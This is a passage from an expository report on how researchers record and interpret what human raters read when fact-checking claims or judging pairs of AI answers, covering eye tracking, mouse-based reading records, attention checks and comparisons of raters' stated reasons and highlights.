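Shi, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Interactive AI Design on User Behavior*, had 40 people check 24 claims about COVID-19, such as whether people without symptoms can transmit it. A mock fact-checking system showed each claim above five news headlines. Next to each headline, it showed the source's name, a rating of the source's reputation, and whether the article supported the claim. Participants could also open the articles.

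Participants looked most at the headlines and least at the claim itself, and spent more time reading the articles than using the checking page. Claims with no settled answer got more attention than true or false ones. Participants also rated each claim before and after checking it, but the researchers left those ratings out of this analysis, so it can't show whether believers and doubters looked at different evidence.

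In *Factuality Checking in News Headlines with Eye Tracking*, Hansen, Hansen and colleagues (2020) showed 55 people 108 headlines, three at a time. They had made 36 of them false by changing a few words, for example turning "most expensive" into "least expensive". Participants spent less time overall looking at the false headlines. They paused on them less often, but each pause lasted about as long as on the true ones.

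This doesn't show that people avoid what they disbelieve. Participants had to pick the most recent headline and didn't know that any were false, and the researchers had chosen topics unlikely to provoke strong feelings. Gaze was also a weak signal of whether a headline was true. A model that used 28 people's gaze to sort true headlines from false ones was right 63% of the time, while calling every headline true would have been right 67% of the time. Other studies suggest the opposite. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* (Wong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that people typically look longer at fake news than at real news.

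The tools people use can affect their attention to sources, even when their values are similar. Ma, Yue and Li (2026), in *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*, randomly assigned 96 students to use a chatbot, a search engine or both. The researchers gave the students problems about online shops' after-sales rules and told all of them to check relevant claims.

| Tools | Share of gaze time on source evidence | Students who tried to cross-check | Trust, out of 5 |
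|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot only | 11.8% | 25% | 4.18 |
| Search engine only | 22.7% | 69% | 3.42 |
| Both | 27.9% | 78% | 3.74 |

The tools probably caused most of the difference between the groups' gaze records, since the groups had similar levels of trust and experience beforehand. Some of the difference was unavoidable, because students with only the chatbot couldn't open web pages. For them, cross-checking meant asking the chatbot for a second source. Someone who saw only the gaze records might conclude instead that the first group cared less about sources.

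### What pupils reveal about belief

Pupils widen with mental effort, so some researchers measure them to study how people handle evidence against their beliefs. Shi, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2023), in *True or false?*, apparently used data from the same 40 people as the 2022 paper. They expected headlines that contradicted a participant's belief to take more effort. Pupils were wider for these headlines when the claim was true, but when it was false, they were wider for headlines that agreed with the belief. There was no significant effect overall.

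The effort of processing denials may be a simpler explanation for much of both results. Pupils were wider whenever a headline denied the claim. Because participants' beliefs were mostly correct or moved towards the truth, a denial tended to contradict their belief when the claim was true and support their belief when the claim was false.

*Eye of the beholder* (Lozito, Piga and colleagues, 2026), which attracted attention for linking gaze to belief in fake news, also measured pupils. Participants judged real and false headlines, then played a game in which choosing certain headlines earned rewards. Dolan (2026), in *Your eyes reveal how strongly you believe fake news*, reports that 28 participants judged 324 headlines and bet up to 99 cents on each judgment to show their confidence. Their pupils were wider before confident judgments. In the game, they learned faster when the rewards went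 to headlines they had judged true than when the rewards depended on how confident they had been.

Afterwards, they rarely changed their minds about a headline, especially if they had been confident, and this held whether they were right or wrong. The experiment is good evidence that beliefs affect learning. But pupil size doesn't show which evidence a person chose to look at, and the game changed the rewards without offering any evidence against the headlines.

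### Reading a correction without accepting it

How a correction is presented affects how quickly people find the important part. In Wellons and Wahlheim (2025), *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections*, 52 students rated headlines, read corrections, and rated the headlines again. Some corrections first repeated the false headline with a label saying it was false. After this reminder, students looked at the corrected detail sooner and later believed the false headline less. They also spent twice as long looking at the headlines when the reminder was included, which may explain part of the benefit. The researchers avoided highly partisan subjects to keep politics from complicating the results.

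Wong and colleagues tracked 74 people as they read 12 news stories. In one story, an early report blamed arson for a fire, and in some versions a later report said lightning had caused it. The researchers measured how far readers' conclusions still relied on the first cause, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.70 without a correction, 0.55 with a correction that gave only the new cause, and 0.49 with one that also mentioned the original cause. When the correction gave only the new cause, readers failed to name that cause about a third of the time. These readers may have looked at the correction without taking it in.

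However, the scale mixes memory with opinion. One of its questions was whether the government should spend more on preventing arson. Someone could accept that lightning caused this fire and still say yes.

### When an omission expresses a value

A rater's values can influence her label by changing how she weighs the evidence and, if they guide her attention, by changing which evidence she finds. This second effect makes it harder to tell missed evidence from differing values.

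Leo may have avoided the household survey because he expected it to favor the mayor. If reading it would change his label, it still counts as missed evidence. Showing him the survey would settle this claim, but he might skip the same kind of source next time.

Alternatively, he may distrust the institute that ran the survey so much that reading it wouldn't have changed his label. His distrust may reflect his politics, but it also rests on a belief about the institute's reliability, which someone could check. Or he may stop after one source to save time because he thinks a wrong label on this claim would do little harm, which is a judgment about how much checking the claim deserves.

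So a developer can't always divide disagreement into percentages due to missed evidence and to values. If Dana and Leo disagree only because their politics led them to different pages, showing each of them both pages would remove the whole disagreement, and so would giving them the same politics. Each cause accounts for 100% of the disagreement, so the shares add up to 200%.

### Why observation is not enough

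Gaze records can also make evidence look more persuasive than it is. Suppose 100 raters judge the burglary claim, and half support the mayor. Eighty percent of supporters and 20% of opponents read the survey. Supporters reject the claim 90% of the time and opponents 10% of the time, whether or not they read the survey.

In this example, the survey changes nobody's mind. Yet 74% of the 50 raters who read it reject the claim, compared with 26% of the 50 who didn't. A developer with only the gaze records could easily conclude that the survey is decisive and the other raters missed it. If the developer instead chose at random who had to read the survey, about 50% of each group would reject the claim, which would show that the survey had no effect.

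Resnick and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind, randomly assigning online workers to one of three ways of judging how misleading news articles were on a scale from 1 to 7. The first group only opened the article. The second also had to search for evidence and submit the best link they found. The third reviewed up to four of those links, including the most popular ones among liberals, moderates and conservatives. In each condition, 18 liberals, 18 moderates and 18 conservatives rated each of 368 articles.

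The table gives the correlation between liberals' and conservatives' average ratings, where 1 means the two averages rise and fall together perfectly. The first collection consisted of articles Facebook had flagged for possible fact-checking. The second consisted of popular articles from mainstream and low-quality sites.

| Articles | No research | Own search | Supplied links |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
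| First collection, political | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| First collection, not political | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Second collection | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Looking at outside evidence brought the two sides closer, mainly in the first collection, so some of their disagreement about its political articles probably came from evidence that one or both sides hadn't seen. The rest could reflect differences in values, in knowledge, or in evidence that neither condition brought to light. Resnick and colleagues say they cannot separate ideological bias from differences in expertise. Some of the remaining gap is also noise, since even random groups of 18 workers who did their own searches correlated at 0.94 rather than 1.

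Random assignment didn't make the groups perfectly comparable, because more people dropped out or failed the instructions quiz when the task was harder. Of those assigned to do their own search, 28% qualified, compared with 41% of those who did no research. The remaining searchers may therefore have been more conscientious. But this can't easily explain the result for the group given links, because 39% of that group qualified and it had the highest overall correlation.

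Agreement also didn't guarantee accuracy. Panels of five or more workers matched professional journalists' ratings better when the workers had done their own searches than when they had been given links. Resnick and colleagues suggest that people who read the same links may make the same mistakes.

### How selective are people?

The low correlation on political articles when raters did no research is consistent with selective looking, since each side may have read different news beforehand. In the experiment by Lozito and colleagues, some participants stuck to their confident judgments, which also makes it plausible that people neglect evidence against their beliefs. But neither finding shows that people avoided looking at such evidence.

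The evidence against strong selectivity is more direct. On the political articles in the first collection, having liberals and conservatives search for evidence themselves brought their judgments closer together about as much as giving them links did. Searching should have had little effect if they had looked only for support for their own side. The most popular link among liberals was also often the most popular among moderates or conservatives. However, the instructions asked workers to look for supporting or challenging evidence, and workers had to submit a link. People who can check as little as they like may be more selective.

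Gaze experiments haven't settled whether beliefs steer what people look at, partly because Hansen et al. and Wellons and Wahlheim deliberately avoided the subjects where selective looking seems most likely. A better test would record which pages people on each side open when checking a politically charged claim, then show a random subset of those people the pages they skipped. In the re-judgment test, a researcher applies this second step to individual raters by pointing out evidence and asking them to judge again.

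### Disagreements with an automated checker

Researchers can also look for missed evidence where people and automated fact-checkers disagree. Wei and colleagues (2024) introduced one such checker, SAFE, in *Long-form factuality in large language models*. It splits a long answer into individual facts, searches Google for each one, and uses a language model to judge whether the results support it. SAFE's labels matched those of crowd raters on 72% of about 16,000 facts. The researchers then checked 100 of the disagreements themselves and sided with SAFE in 76.

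The crowd raters worked from Wikipedia, while the researchers used the whole web. Some of the crowd's mistakes may have been reasonable conclusions from the pages they had. A wider search might have corrected those mistakes, but rereading the same pages more carefully wouldn't have.

Other researchers soon adopted SAFE's procedure. *FactAlign* (2024), which trains language models to give more accurate long answers, searched Wikipedia instead of Google to save money. Its counts of supported facts correlated with SAFE's at 0.93, and its counts of unsupported facts at 0.82. The paper concludes that the change made little difference, but the lower correlation for unsupported facts fits the idea that failing to find support depends heavily on where one looks.

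*DeepFact* (2026) compares a newer checker with existing human labels. On one set of 200 claims, the checker disagreed with 36 labels, and the researchers attributed 32 of these to likely problems with the labels. Some claims were subjective or ambiguous, and for others the evidence the researchers found fitted the checker's verdict better. On another set, the checker disagreed with 90 of 200 labels. Many of these cases were hard to settle because the original raters hadn't recorded their reasons.

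In both projects, the researchers who had built the checker also reviewed its disagreements, which could have biased them in its favor.

The experts who worked on *NewsBench* recorded their reasoning, which helped the researchers find out why the experts disagreed. One claim said that most states openly regard the structure of the UN Security Council as having a serious legitimacy problem. Experts could read the same government statements and still disagree about whether there were enough of them to support "most states". More searching might not resolve that disagreement, so the researchers had their top tier of experts decide the final labels and give further guidance on ambiguous claims.

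## Recording what preference raters read

A rater who compares two AI answers has most of what she needs on one screen, whereas a fact-checker may need any page on the web. If one answer recommends an unsafe dose, a developer can mark those words and check whether each rater read them. Ordinary preference datasets don't allow this check because they store the vote and at most a short comment. Recording what raters read takes extra equipment or a different interface.

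### From eye trackers to blurred text

A laboratory eye tracker gives the most precise record, but it may not be accurate enough to show which line of ordinary text someone is reading. *Unknown Word Detection for English as a Second Language (ESL) Learners* (2025) puts the height of a line of single-spaced, 10-point text on a laptop at 3 to 5 millimeters. A tracker has to be accurate to about 0.3 to 0.6 degrees to distinguish lines of that height, but most have errors of 0.2 to 1.1 degrees. The error grows as readers shift in their seats.

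Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, worked hard to reduce this error. They had 24 people each compare 30 pairs of chatbot answers, which averaged 58 words. Participants looked at a cross before each answer, and the researchers used the gap between the cross and the recorded gaze to correct the data that followed. If the gaze seemed to jump to a neighboring line while moving to the right, software moved it back. Even so, the researchers replaced two participants because of poor recordings. The experiment yielded about 720 judgments, a tiny fraction of the number in Nvidia's preference dataset.

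Webcams cost almost nothing because most raters already have one, but they are much less accurate. In *How Well Does Webcam Eye Tracking Work "in the Wild"?*, Belopolsky and Perdreau (2026) tested their company's tracker, Chiasm, on 505 people using their own computers. Right after calibration, it was off by an average of 2.4 centimeters, or five to eight lines of the laptop text. After a three-minute game that encouraged people to move their heads, the error was 3.8 centimeters. Glasses increased the error. In a direct comparison, the popular free tracker WebGazer was off by 4.5 centimeters and Chiasm by 2.2. *Human versus Computer Vision* (2026) reports a similar error for WebGazer, a median of 3.7 degrees, or about 4 centimeters at a normal viewing distance. A webcam may show which of two answers a rater is looking at, but not whether she read the line with the dose.

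A third method uses the mouse instead of a camera. In *Mouse Tracking for Reading (MoTR)*, Wilcox, Ding and colleagues blurred a text except for a small area around the pointer, so people had to move the mouse to read. The time the pointer spent on each word correlated well with eye-tracking data for the same text. The method runs in a web browser, and readers can skip words or go back. In *Exploring Mouse Tracking for Reading on Romanian Data*, Popescu and Nisioi (2025) tried it with five people and widened the line spacing so readers wouldn't uncover neighboring lines by accident. The five answered 88.5% of the comprehension questions correctly, so they could evidently follow the text.

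However, blurring changes how people read. A rater might normally notice a bold number from several lines away, but the blur prevents this.

The simplest way to record what raters read is to log time, scrolling and mouse movements, which any website can do. If the end of a long answer never scrolled into view, the rater can't have read it. If it did, she may still not have read it, and a short answer needs no scrolling at all. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements and webcam gaze of 59 online workers who questioned chatbots about topics of their choice. The mouse followed the gaze closely for medium and long answers, where people had to scroll, but only weakly for short ones.

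Logs can help auditors find labels that deserve a second check. Peters, Hashemi and Rae (2023), in *Generalizable Error Modeling for Search Relevance Data Annotation Tasks*, trained a model on 42,611 expert-checked labels from 751 raters of search results. The model used the time spent on each task, the rater's past errors and many features of the task. Given one wrong label and one right one, versions of the model rated the wrong one as more likely to be an error 65% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Such rankings can save auditors time, but they don't show what a rater overlooked.

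### How 300 raters read 1,000 pairs of answers

The best evidence on how preference raters read comes from PreferRead, a dataset that de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) present in *Tracing How Annotators Think*. They randomly selected 1,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's public preference dataset, leaving out the longest. A prompt and its two answers averaged 356 words. The researchers recruited 300 raters online and paid each $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs, with three raters judging each pair. Raters read the blurred text by moving a mouse over it, and the researchers counted a word as read if the pointer stayed on it for at least 160 milliseconds.

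The raters often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.25, which is low but within the usual range for subjective tasks.

On average, the raters read 55% of the words in the answers and 59% of those in the prompts. Some of this skipping is normal, since readers pass quickly over words like "a" and "the". But the raters rarely skipped words near the beginning of an answer and skipped more towards the end. They skipped an average of 21.7 words in the answer they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose. These averages are too small to include every unread word, so they presumably cover only longer gaps or unread endings.

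De Langis and colleagues suggest that raters often recognize the weaker answer early and stop reading it. Some answers may also have lost because raters never reached their best part. For oversight, though, the unread end of the chosen answer is the bigger concern, because only a fault in the answer a rater prefers might change her vote.

The blurred display could have encouraged this skipping, because moving the mouse takes effort. But Chang and colleagues, who didn't blur their text, also found that people paid most attention to the early part of an answer. Some of their participants barely read the answers at all. Their webcam data were coarse, but two methods this different are unlikely to produce the same pattern by chance.

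In 54% of PreferRead trials, the rater left the prompt or an answer and later came back to it. Raters returned to the answer they chose in 38% of trials and to the one they rejected in 25%. When they re-read anything, they usually read their chosen answer last, perhaps to confirm their decision.

Re-reading was more common among raters who agreed with each other (p = 0.001). Looping, or going back and forth between the two answers, was more common among those who disagreed (p = 0.002). Raters who disagreed also read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. Close calls likely cause both the hesitation and the disagreement. People in the line experiment likewise took longest when the two lines were equally close to the target. Looping may therefore help developers recognize close calls, but they can learn little from it about missed evidence.

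The link between re-reading and agreement is also weaker evidence of quality than it looks. PreferRead has no known right answers, so it can't show whether re-reading made raters more accurate. Raters can agree because they missed the same fault.

### Coverage of the decisive passage

Raters who agreed had read 58% of the words and raters who disagreed had read 57%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.68). De Langis and colleagues conclude that skimming doesn't necessarily harm the quality of labels. Of the words that at least one rater in a pair had focused on, both had focused on 16% when they agreed and 13% when they disagreed. This difference was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons (p = 0.021 before correction).

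Missed evidence could still cause many of these disagreements. Total coverage gives every word the same weight, but a decisive passage may be only six words long. Six words are 1.7% of a 356-word item, so a rater could read everything except the unsafe dose and still have 98% coverage. Averaging over 1,000 pairs shrinks the effect further, because many pairs probably contain no decisive passage. The overlap measure has the same weakness, since two raters can focus on nearly all the same words even if only one of them focuses on the dose.

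A more useful measure is

coverage of the decisive passage = words of the passage that the rater read / words in the passage.

Suppose the two painkiller answers have 200 words each, and six words near the end of answer A give the unsafe dose. The three raters might read as follows:

| Rater | Answer A read | Answer B read | Both answers | Dose passage read | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 44% | 72% | 58% | 0 of 6 words | A |
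| Paul | 60% | 56% | 58% | 5 of 6 words | B |
| Ruth | 62% | 54% | 58% | 6 of 6 words | A |

All three have the same total coverage, but only Ines skipped the dose. Her vote needs a second look, even though it matches Ruth's and is on the winning side. Paul and Ruth both spent time on the passage, so asking Ruth to reread it would probably achieve little. She may disagree with Paul about what matters, or she may not know that the dose is unsafe. Her reading record would look the same in both cases.

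A developer should check whether the rater read the words that make the passage decisive, such as the number and the unit. If Paul skipped only the word "a", he has still read the dose, but if he skipped the number, he hasn't.

Somebody also has to know which passage is decisive, which is easy when the developer planted the fault. For an ordinary pair, the developer could list the passages that one rater read and another skipped, but with an overlap of only 13% to 16%, the list would be long. Experts or a language model could pick out the passages that seem important. Even then, as with the burglary survey, a rater who skipped a passage might have voted the same way after reading it.

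De Langis and colleagues recommend asking raters comprehension questions about the later part of each answer. Together with the pointer record, a question such as "What daily dose does answer A recommend?" would show whether a rater had taken in the passage as well as moved the pointer over it. Asking this before the vote would also draw the rater's attention to the dose. A question asked after the vote could not affect that label, though raters would probably learn to read the endings of later answers more carefully.

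### Attention checks and timing filters

Some teams test whether raters are paying attention instead of recording what they read. For *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), researchers put three attention checks in every batch of 30 social media posts. Each check told the rater which label to select, and the researchers discarded the work of anyone who failed two of the three. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a preference dataset for which 9.4% of tasks in the training phase were attention tests. The dataset's creators removed more than 350 raters who failed several quality or performance checks.

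Researchers often publish too little detail for readers to judge how carefully raters worked. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined papers on long AI-generated texts and found that only about half included guidelines for the human evaluation or justified the choice of qualities to judge.

Attention checks are good at catching people who click at random, but Ines would pass most of them. An instruction to choose a particular label stands out, especially at the top of an item, which she always reads. An instruction in the last line of a long answer would be more likely to catch her. But it would test whether she usually reads to the end, and a rater who does can still skip the one sentence that matters.

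"Golden questions" are harder to recognize because they look like ordinary items, but the developer already knows the answers. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) found in experiments with online workers that these questions revealed raters' behavior better than explicit instructions did. They describe each rater's effort by a single number θ between 0 and 1. In one version of their model, θ works like Xing's attention multiplier β, except that each rater has one θ, whereas β can differ from one pair to the next. A careful rater who overlooks one passage may have a θ close to 1 but a β close to 0 for the pair that contains it, and a good average score on golden questions can't reveal that lapse.

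The choice of golden questions adds to the problem. Liu and colleagues recommend pairs whose answer is highly certain, and use a reward model to find them. The responses in such pairs will tend to differ obviously. If the reward model was trained on ratings from people who missed unsafe doses, it may also assign high certainty to the wrong answer. A developer could instead have experts write golden questions with buried faults, but would need a lot of them, because a rater who misses one buried fault in 20 still has a 36% chance of getting 20 such questions all right.

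Timing filters have a similar limit. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, two 200-word answers take 100 seconds to read in full. A filter can easily catch someone who votes after five seconds. But skipping the six words about the dose saves only a second and a half, much less than the normal variation between readers. Ines may not save any time, because she reads more of answer B than the others do.

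### Gaze as a signal for reward models

Most researchers who record gaze during preference rating want to predict which answer people will prefer. Chang and colleagues trained a model on features such as how far a person read and how long the mouse stayed on each answer. It predicted preferences correctly 64% of the time, compared with about 55% for models given only the text. Removing the mouse data reduced accuracy more than removing the gaze data. People were more likely to prefer an answer if they had read further into it.

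The researchers then used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models, and had another model score the results from 1 to 10. Predictions based on mouse data without gaze raised the average score by 0.35 points, compared with 0.12 for predictions based on text and 0.11 for the workers' own votes. The comparison with the votes isn't quite fair, because the predictions came with confidence levels that the training method could use. When the predictions also used gaze, the gain fell to 0.19, perhaps because the webcam data were noisy.

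Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Eye to AI*, added gaze features directly to a reward model. With one version of Llama 3 as the base model, the best settings raised accuracy from 65.9% to 70.2% on one public dataset and from 54.7% to 62.3% on another. The test sets were small, so the first gain amounts to about 18 of 416 pairs.

The gaze in this experiment was synthetic. Two models predicted it from the text, so it contains no information about what the raters of those answers read or skipped. It can't show that Ines stopped before the dose. One of the models learned from people reading roughly 800 separate sentences, which probably taught it little about how readers tire of a long answer. The improvement must come from something else, such as a better estimate of which words are hard to read.

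Predicting votes more accurately does not always improve oversight. Suppose seven of ten raters stop reading before they reach the dose and choose answer A. Of the three who see it, two choose B and one, like Ruth, chooses A. A reward model that predicts the overall vote perfectly will score A higher, and training will push the language model towards answers like A. If the reward model also learns that people prefer answers they read for longer, it may give higher scores to answers with engaging openings, whatever comes later. Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues warn that both human feedback and gaze predictors carry over biases from their training data.

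A developer could instead use real reading records to decide how much to trust each vote. If Ines never reached the dose, the developer could give her label less weight on this pair or send the pair back to her. None of these projects tested that approach.

### What a long look means

The studies also conflict on whether a longer look means that a person likes an answer. Chang and colleagues found that people spent more time on answers they liked, while in OASST-ETC people spent longer on each word of the rejected answers. Both could be true if people read further into a good answer but slow down over the wording of a bad one. The effect in OASST-ETC was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Synthetic gaze showed a weaker version of it, so part of it probably comes from the wording itself. "Rejected" also refers to ratings in the original dataset, so the result doesn't show how people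 read an answer they are about to reject themselves.

In *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, Resulbegoviq, Hlebec and colleagues (2026) reviewed 23 studies with 778 participants. They warned against treating gaze as a direct record of thought, since the same gaze pattern can have different causes. Where other evidence helped to interpret them, long looks were more often associated with difficulty, uncertainty or checking than with preference. They recommend combining gaze with measures such as comprehension tests, ratings and interviews.

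This warning applies less to text that a rater never reached. If the pointer never uncovered the dose, the rater can't have read it there. It is less safe to infer a considered judgment from a long look, and a developer would need that inference to treat Ruth's vote as a value difference. Her stated reasons could help support it.

### Slower reading and privacy

Blurred text slows raters down. In PreferRead they read at about 180 to 190 words a minute, roughly a fifth to a quarter below the typical speed, although some of the delay may come from comparing the answers. Of 68 people who gave feedback on a pilot version, 20 mentioned the mouse tracking. Eight liked it, some because it helped them focus. Seven disliked it because it slowed them down, and five were neutral. De Langis and colleagues advise paying raters more to make up for the extra time.

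Records of what raters read also raise privacy problems. De Langis and colleagues note that mouse data could reveal who a rater is, and they removed identifying information from their data. Chang and colleagues stored gaze positions but no video, and they worry that research like theirs could encourage companies to track users' mouse movements or even eye movements without consent. An oversight team needs much less data than a company trying to predict preferences. After checking whether a rater reached the decisive passage, the team could keep only that result and delete the rest of the record.

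## Comparing the reasons raters give

A reading record can show that Ruth's pointer crossed the unsafe dose, but not what she thought of it. If raters have to explain their votes, Ruth might write, "The dose is high, but adults can weigh that risk," and Paul might write, "A recommends a dangerous dose." They reach opposite verdicts, but both cite the dose, so it's unlikely that either overlooked it. If Ines writes, "A is clear and gets to the point," she may well have missed the dose.

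Raters' reasons are better evidence of what they saw than of what they missed. A rater who cites a passage has seen it, at least by the time she writes, but one who leaves it out may have missed it or thought it too minor to mention in one sentence. People also differ in how they explain themselves, as *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) found for four raters who had each explained hundreds of labels. So an omission is a reason to follow up with the rater, but it doesn't prove that she missed anything.

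Reasons can also show differences between people who voted the same way, like Ines and Ruth. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that raters may choose the same label but highlight different words to justify it.

### Letting raters reject their own explanations

*VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) presents VariErr ("variation versus error"), a dataset built to separate mistakes from legitimate disagreement. The task is natural language inference, in which raters read a premise and a hypothesis and decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). Values play little part in this task, but people often disagree because they interpret the sentences differently.

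Four raters labeled 500 items. They could choose more than one label per item and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, which produced 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, each rater saw all the explanations for every item, including her own, without names, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. A label counts as an error if none of the raters who gave it to that item judged that their own explanation made sense.

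In one item, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents each, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. Two raters chose neutral because the premise gives no maximum price. One chose contradiction because the text gave a price of 5 or 6 cents, not $5. Another chose entailment and wrote only "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper."

The raters who chose "contradiction" and "entailment" later rejected their own explanations, so both labels count as errors. The one who chose "contradiction" probably missed the decisive words "as low as". But two of the other three raters accepted that explanation, so a majority vote among those three would have kept the label.

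If we count each label once per item, the raters gave 878 labels and stood by 749 of them. The other 129, or 14.7%, were errors. Removing the rejected explanations raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. But the items still had 1.5 labels each on average, down from 1.76, so much of the disagreement remained. The error rate is probably higher than for ordinary items, because all 500 came from a collection on which earlier raters had disagreed.

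These errors are also not quite the same as missed evidence. A rater may reject her own explanation because she misread a sentence, picked the wrong label, or was persuaded by someone else's argument. But if she skips the same words again, she will stand by her mistake.

### Finding the errors automatically

The second round of judgments takes a lot of work, so Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested whether other methods could find the 129 errors without it. Each method ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious.

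| Method | Errors among the 100 most suspicious labels |
|---|---|
| Random order | 15 |
| Three methods that track how a small model learns each label | 18 to 24 |
| GPT-3.5 | 21 |
| Labels from 100 crowd workers | 35 |
| Labels from VariErr's four raters | 42 |
| GPT-4 | 46 |
| The other raters' judgments of the explanations | 47 |

GPT-4 did almost as well as the other raters. The two GPT models could read the explanations, which gave them an advantage over the three learning-based methods. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so current models would probably do better.

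Of GPT-4's 54 false alarms in the top 100, at least 43 were labels on items with more than one valid label. This pattern is more worrying than the count alone, because GPT-4 mostly mistook legitimate disagreement for error, the confusion that VariErr was meant to resolve.

Later projects have built on the dataset. *EVADE* (2025) uses language models to both generate and validate explanations, and *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) models how each rater explains her labels.

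### Careless raters or strict judges?

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalyzed VariErr to find what predicts whether a rater will reject her own explanation. Rejection depended heavily on the rater and almost not at all on the item. They estimate that a typical rater would reject about 7% of her own explanations. A rater whose tendency to reject was one standard deviation above average would reject about 21%, and a rater one standard deviation below average would reject about 2%.

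On ambiguous items, raters were also much more likely to make "errors" in the sense of departing from the consensus, but less likely to make them in the sense of disowning the label they had given. Chew and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement reflects stable differences in interpretation. They offer this as evidence, not proof, since raters might also agree because they share a shortcut or had the same training.

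The self-rejections may have another explanation. Across all the judgments, whether an explanation was accepted depended heavily on who was judging it and hardly at all on who had written it. A rater who rejected many of their own labels may therefore have been strict in the second round rather than careless in the first. Because there were only four raters, a different panel could have produced quite a different error rate.

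*ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic online comments, describes a more direct approach. Raters reviewed their answers alongside the other raters' choices, corrected their mistakes and sorted the disagreements. Some disagreements came from errors, some had two correct answers, and some followed from an earlier disagreement about the same comment. A final category held those the raters couldn't explain in any of these ways. It would include disagreements over values, but also those where a rater missed the same evidence twice.

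### Shared highlights in hate speech labels

Highlights are easier to compare than written explanations. *HateXplain* (2020) traces highlighting to Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, who in 2007 had raters mark the text that supported their labels. The HateXplain dataset contains about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab. Three raters labeled each post normal, offensive or hate speech, and highlighted words to justify the last two labels. The raters often disagreed, with an alpha of 0.42 for labels and 0.49 for highlights.

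In June 2026, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, used the highlights to test whether careless reading explains the disagreement. Of 950 disputed posts in the test portion of the dataset, 405 had split raters only between "offensive" and "hate speech". The researchers compared pairs of raters on such posts using a measure called Jaccard similarity:

overlap = words that both raters highlighted / words that at least one of them highlighted.

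Suppose a post reads, "The lazy stupid Ruritanians next door are ruining this street." Omar labels it hate speech and highlights "lazy stupid Ruritanians" and "ruining this street". Kate labels it offensive and highlights the same words except "Ruritanians". They share five of the six highlighted words, so their overlap is 5/6, or 0.83.

Among pairs who chose different labels, 58.2% had an overlap of at least 0.5, and some had highlighted exactly the same words. Average overlap was 0.586 for pairs with different labels and 0.568 for those with the same label, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.77). Muhumuza and colleagues infer that raters mostly read the same content but disagreed about when offensive content becomes hateful.

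The comparison with same-label pairs gives this inference some support. On each of these posts, two raters chose one label and the third chose the other. On average, the third rater's highlights matched the other two raters' highlights no less well than those two raters' highlights matched each other. If the third rater had usually missed a large part of the evidence, her highlights should have matched less well.

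But Kate and Omar show that a rater can miss something important despite a high overlap. The word "Ruritanians" turns an insult to some neighbors into an attack on a nationality. If Kate didn't take it in, she missed the decisive passage, yet her overlap is still 0.83. As with reading coverage, checking only the decisive words would be more useful.

The posts themselves may also produce much of the overlap. Many are short, and almost any rater would highlight a slur or insult. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) left the "offensive" posts out of its main analysis because their highlights were too hard to separate from those for hate speech. It's hard to tell whether 0.586 is high without knowing how much two raters' highlights would overlap by chance.

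The choice of posts matters even more. A rater who overlooks an insult will probably label the post normal and highlight nothing. The analysis excludes every post that anyone labeled normal, so it leaves out the disagreements in which a rater is most likely to have missed something. It therefore can't show that careless reading is rare in the dataset as a whole.

Another review suggests that mistakes are fairly common. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a model that disagreed with 597 of 1,922 HateXplain labels. Two researchers examined these cases and judged 335 problematic, including posts that insulted people for their identity but were labeled normal. They reviewed only cases where the model disagreed with the label, so the rate would be lower in a random sample. Some of their 335 judgments may also reflect their own idea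 of hate speech.

Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that with three raters per post, a two-to-one split could come from one rater's misreading. Even when raters who disagree highlight the same text, that doesn't prove their values differ, because they may have understood the definition of hate speech differently.

### Judging the same list of evidence

Omissions would be easier to interpret if every rater had to respond to the same list of evidence. Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Whose Values Are Generated?*, a study of the cultural values in AI-generated images. Language models listed details that might express a value, such as a teacher leaning towards a student who is speaking, which might express equality. People and an automatic reviewer then accepted or rejected each item.

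The test covered 60 images. Three people reviewed each one, and the automatic reviewer was a majority vote of three models. The researchers used two lists, one from models that had seen the image and one from models that had read only a description of the scene.

| Source of the list | Both accepted | Only people accepted | Only the machine accepted | Both rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 489 | 170 | 40 | 78 |
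| Description | 110 | 150 | 23 | 849 |

In 170 of the 210 disagreements about the image-based list, and 150 of the 173 about the other list, the machine rejected an item that people accepted. Lyu and colleagues call these omissions, but the machine had a written description of each item, so it hadn't overlooked them in the ordinary sense.

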